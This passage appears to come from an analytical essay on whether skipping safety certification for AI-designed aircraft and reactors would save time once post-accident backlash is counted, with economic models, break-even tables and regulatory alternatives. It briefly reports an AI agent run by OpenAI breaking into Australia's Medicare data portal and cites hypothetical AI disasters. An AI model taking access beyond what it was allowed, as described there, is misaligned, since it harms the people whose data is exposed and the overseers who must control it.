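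The NRC uses AI too. Its chief data officer, Basia Sall, said in June that AI was shortening reviews, by months according to Graham's *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (2026). Ordinary changes in management had already cut up to eight months from some reviews by late 2025, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement comes from AI. Sall had earlier said that adopting AI too fast "would actually set us back", according to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026).

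### Predictions of a backlash

People have argued for years about whether an AI disaster would cause a lasting backlash. Nearly all of them mean a backlash against AI itself, so their arguments apply only by analogy to AI-designed aircraft and reactors.

Trevor Klee predicted a long delay in an essay for a forecasting contest. He expects a mishap with a moderately capable AI, such as a school security system that keeps the doors locked during a shooting. He thinks the resulting rules would delay by decades the arrival of AI that can match people at most tasks, and that China would follow because its government suppresses anything that threatens its control. His main historical evidence is Three Mile Island, which he treats as the turning point for nuclear power. But reactor orders had collapsed before the accident, so the example supports a much shorter delay than he suggests.

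Just Security, a law and policy site, published a similar warning in early 2025. The article links Three Mile Island to a 72 percent fall in reactor construction worldwide and says countries became more than 90 percent less likely to build reactors after Chernobyl. Both figures are well above Csereklyei's estimates. The article recommends light oversight and a central system for reporting AI incidents, which would be sensible even if the backlash were smaller.

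In *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed if a lab causes a major disaster*, the pseudonymous writer lc (2022) expects politicians to act when they have an obvious company to blame. In lc's scenario, a large technology company releases AI agents that people install in infrastructure and military equipment, and the agents kill many people. Politicians compete to condemn the company, and Congress creates an agency like the Food and Drug Administration, which approves drugs.

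Several commenters on the post were less sure. Rob Bensinger thought a disaster could either slow AI down or speed it up. TekhneMakre pointed out that the chips used for AI have many other uses, so a ban would be hard to define. Jackson Wagner expected a disaster to stop the leading projects for a while, until others started up abroad or in secret. Another commenter noted that the strict nuclear rules hardly affected military programs.

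Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, doubts that a disaster would lead to good rules without years of groundwork. In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (2025), she imagines an AI that kills thousands of intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update, and by the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest. This seems less likely after an aircraft or reactor accident, because investigators have wreckage to examine and everyone knows who made the machine. Hardware makers should therefore expect a quicker reaction than AI companies would face, and probably one aimed at the right machine.

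In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to block a huge acceleration in economic growth, because rivalry between countries would overcome most restrictions. Since AI promises both enormous wealth and military power, they expect restrictions on it to work more like nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. They also cite England's bans meant to keep industrial machinery and skilled workers at home. Smugglers defeated the bans, and Parliament had repealed them by the 1840s. But Erdil and Besiroglu do not rule out effective regulation, especially after large, visible failures.

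Rivalry between countries protects weapons and power plants more than airliners. A government can keep using a weapon or a power plant at home whatever other countries think, but an airliner has to land abroad, where other governments can restrict it. China grounded the 737 MAX two days before the United States did.

### Official reactions in 2026

Recent AI incidents give some idea of how quickly officials react. In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, but the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and by November his government was planning tighter rules, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission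 confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

Officials therefore began to respond within weeks or months of learning about incidents that did little direct harm. But the investigations did not stop either company from selling its models. These cases are better evidence of how soon a backlash can start than of how long one would last.

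### What economic models suggest

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast an economy should adopt a new technology that might turn out to be disastrous. In their model, waiting has a benefit because each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. A sector should switch when

αQ(N) − Q(O) > μλη × [Q(O) / (r − g(O)) − (α − δ)Q(N) / (r − g(N))]

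Q(N) and Q(O) are the quality of the new and old technology, and g(N) and g(O) are their growth rates. α measures how well the new technology suits the sector, δ is the damage it would do after a disaster, and r is the rate at which people discount the future. The left side is the gain from switching now. On the right, μ is the current belief that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, η is the chance that the sector could not switch back, and the bracket is the loss if it can't.

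The economists work through an example with a 20 percent chance that the new technology will prove disastrous. If it does, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, and a sector that has adopted the technology has a 50 percent chance of being unable to switch back. If the old technology grows by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one grows by 3.8 percent, it should take almost 60, because the potential damage grows with the technology. When the damage is small compared with the benefits, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

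Acemoglu and Lensman have general-purpose technologies like AI in mind. Most hardware is easier to give up. An airline, for example, can park a new jet and fly an old one. If η is zero, the right side of the formula becomes zero, and a sector should switch as soon as the new technology is better. The model therefore gives a reason to be much more patient with hardware that a country can't easily replace or clean up after, such as a large fleet of reactors.

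Their model also assumes that people learn about the danger at the same rate no matter how few sectors use the technology. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, assumes instead that people learn only by using it. If half the economy uses a technology for one period without harm, a 20 percent suspicion that it is dangerous falls to about 11 percent. If the whole economy uses it, the suspicion falls to zero. The fall to zero is too optimistic for hardware, because a whole fleet can fly safely for a year while cracks grow in every aircraft.

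Gans also warns about lock-in, citing the water-cooled reactors that grew out of submarine designs. A country that builds thousands of copies of its first acceptable design may get locked into it too.

One of Erdil and Besiroglu's models shows why companies would press so hard to remove a slow step. In it, AI makes most tasks almost free, but the economy still needs the rest. With a middling assumption about how much tasks depend on each other, output rises by a factor of 1/s², where s is the share of tasks that AI can't do cheaply. Output would rise a hundredfold if s were a tenth, but only 25-fold if certification and similar steps raised s to a fifth. They consider this weaker than their other arguments, partly because nobody knows s.

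### A break-even test

A simpler calculation can show when certification bypass loses time. Suppose certification delays a field by C years, and a backlash costs D years across a share f of the field. Bypass raises the chance of an accident that triggers such a backlash by Δp. It then loses time on average if

Δp × f × D > C

Take 100 new designs, using invented figures. Each has a 0.5 percent chance of such an accident if it skips certification and a 0.05 percent chance if it doesn't. The chance of at least one accident is

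1 − 0.995^100 = 39.4% without certification

1 − 0.9995^100 = 4.9% with certification

Skipping certification therefore adds about 34.5 percentage points. If certification takes three years, skipping it loses time only if f × D exceeds 3 / 0.345, or about 8.7 years.

| Backlash | Years lost (D) | Share of field (f) | Average loss from bypass, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| one company suspended, as long as Cruise was | 1.2 | 10% | 0.04 |
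| whole field halted, as long as the shuttle after Challenger | 2.7 | 100% | 0.9 |
| half the field halted for a decade | 10 | 50% | 1.7 |
| whole field stalled for 30 years | 30 | 100% | 10.4 |

Only the 30-year stall would lose more time than the three years saved by skipping certification. A halt as long as the shuttle's is shorter than three years, so skipping it would still save time even if that made an accident certain. Most of the accidents since 1930 led to similar or shorter halts, so on these figures a country that cared only about speed would usually gain by skipping certification.

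The result depends heavily on how much of a long stall the accident caused. Three Mile Island was only one cause of the long American stall. If an accident caused only a quarter of a 30-year stall, the average loss would be 2.6 years, and bypassing certification would still save slightly more time than it lost. The test also counts only time and leaves out the deaths from accidents, which certification exists mainly to prevent.

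Companies would want to skip certification even when doing so sets back the whole field. A firm with one design gains three years by skipping it and adds only 0.45 percentage points to the chance of an accident. If an accident would stall the field for 30 years, the firm loses about seven weeks on average from that added risk. But if all 100 firms skip certification, each gains three years and loses more than ten on average. Acemoglu and Lensman find the same problem in their model, where firms adopt a technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A government therefore can't rely on companies' requests for exemptions to judge what is good for the industry.

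### Changing the assumptions

The threshold of 8.7 years moves a long way when the assumptions change.

| Assumption | f × D has to exceed |
|---|---|
| the example above | 8.7 years |
| certification takes 18 months | 4.3 years |
| certification takes 6 months | 1.4 years |
| certification only halves the risk | 17 years |
| uncertified designs have a 2% risk | 3.7 years |
| five generations, each waiting three years | 43 years |

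The strongest argument for skipping certification is that each new generation of hardware would need it again. In an AI-driven industrial boom, engineers might be ready to replace a design within months. If they had to wait three years for each generation to enter service before they could learn from it, they would spend 15 years waiting over five generations. Real delays would be shorter, because engineers can work on the next design while regulators review the last one, and approving a modified design usually takes less time. But the delays would still add up with each generation, unlike the delay from a single halt.

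A country that skips certification also keeps what it gains before an accident, because people have already used the machines and engineers have learned from them. A three-year halt that begins in the tenth year therefore sets the country back less than a three-year wait at the start. This advantage shrinks if the accident leads to a ban, since factories close and skilled workers move to other jobs.

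AI could weaken the case for skipping certification by making it faster. If reviews and tests took only six months, a halt as long as the shuttle's would wipe out the time saved by skipping them. AI should shorten some halts too, because NASA spent much of the shuttle's halt on redesign and testing. But it would do less to speed up elections, court cases or the return of public trust. As certification got faster, long political delays would become the main danger.

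The example also treats the 100 designs as independent. If many firms use the same AI, their designs may share its mistakes. A single accident would then give regulators a good reason to act against the whole field, as they did after Three Mile Island. Shared mistakes make it less likely that at least one design fails, but they make f much larger when one does.

### Hidden faults in a fast-growing fleet

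Some faults appear only after long use, and fast production puts them in many more machines before anyone finds them. Suppose a part cracks after 1,000 cycles and each machine goes through three a day. The first machines would fail after about 11 months. If the fleet doubles every three months, a company that started with 100 machines would have about 1,250 by then, all with the same fault, and more than 90 percent of them would be too new to show it.

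The record of safe use would also make the fleet look safer than it was. Just before the first failure, the fleet would have completed hundreds of thousands of cycles without an accident, but nearly all of them would have been on machines too young to fail. Similarly, a larger fleet of newer Comets would not have revealed the fatigue problem much sooner.

A test rig can expose such a fault much faster than normal use. At one cycle every five minutes, it would reach 1,000 cycles in three and a half days and 10,000 in about five weeks. By waiting five weeks, the company would give up about 30 percent growth in its fleet, but skipping the test could leave it with more than a thousand machines to repair. For this kind of fault, testing before release is almost certainly faster overall.

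Engineers can't speed up every kind of wear so easily. The damage to parts of SL-1 and ML-1 built up as the reactors ran. A harsher test may cause different damage from slow wear, as de Havilland learned when its overload test accidentally strengthened the cabin. AI simulations could help where engineers understand the physics well, but they can also repeat an engineer's wrong assumption. When damage is slow and poorly understood, it is safer to build fewer machines until the oldest have run for longer.

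Reporting delays make the problem worse. Australia learned of the Medicare breach about three months after it happened. If a fleet doubles every three months, a similar delay between the first sign of a fault and the first warning would double the number of faulty machines.

Fast growth does have one advantage for a company, in that a permanent ban is less likely when many customers depend on its fleet, as with cars. But that dependence also makes it harder for officials to ground the machines when they should.

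### Between full certification and none

A remote test site lets companies find faults without endangering people who never agreed to the risk. The government's new test facility in Idaho can hold experimental reactors that produce up to 20 megawatts of heat inside the containment structure of an older reactor, according to Sinha Roy and colleagues. But a test site is less effective at limiting delay than at limiting harm to people. The SL-1 explosion stopped other reactors at the same laboratory for up to two years.

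Test sites save more time if their results count toward later approval. *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data* (Patel, 2026) describes a rule that allows this for reactors. Companies must account for later design changes, and this condition would matter more if AI made such changes easy.

Staged release deals more directly with hidden faults. A regulator could let a company sell a few machines early but cap the fleet until a test machine had completed several times as many cycles as any machine in service. In the earlier example, a cap of 100 would leave 100 machines to repair instead of 1,250. Customers would get the first machines sooner than under full certification, and the regulator could raise the cap quickly if the tests went well. Staged release would work poorly for reactors and other machines where a single early failure could do enormous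 harm.

Acemoglu and Lensman propose a similar approach, which they call a regulatory sandbox, for whole sectors. Sectors where the technology could do little damage may use it freely, while the most dangerous ones wait until it seems safe enough. For hardware, that could mean letting cargo drones that fly over empty land skip most of the approval process, while airliners still go through all of it. This only works if the regulator knows roughly where the dangers lie, and the early history of the Comet shows that even good engineers can be wrong about that.

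Liability would leave the decision to companies but make them pay for the harm they cause. Gans finds that it works better than bans in many cases because it discourages risky designs without stopping safe ones. It works less well when an accident costs more than the company owns. OceanGate suspended all its operations after *Titan* imploded, and a start-up with one reactor could not pay for a contaminated region. Compulsory insurance would help, since an insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to demand tests. But ordinary liability covers injuries and property damage, not the years that rival companies lose when the public turns against their machines. A levy on uncertified hardware could charge for that risk in advance, though regulators would have to set the amount without knowing how likely a long backlash is.
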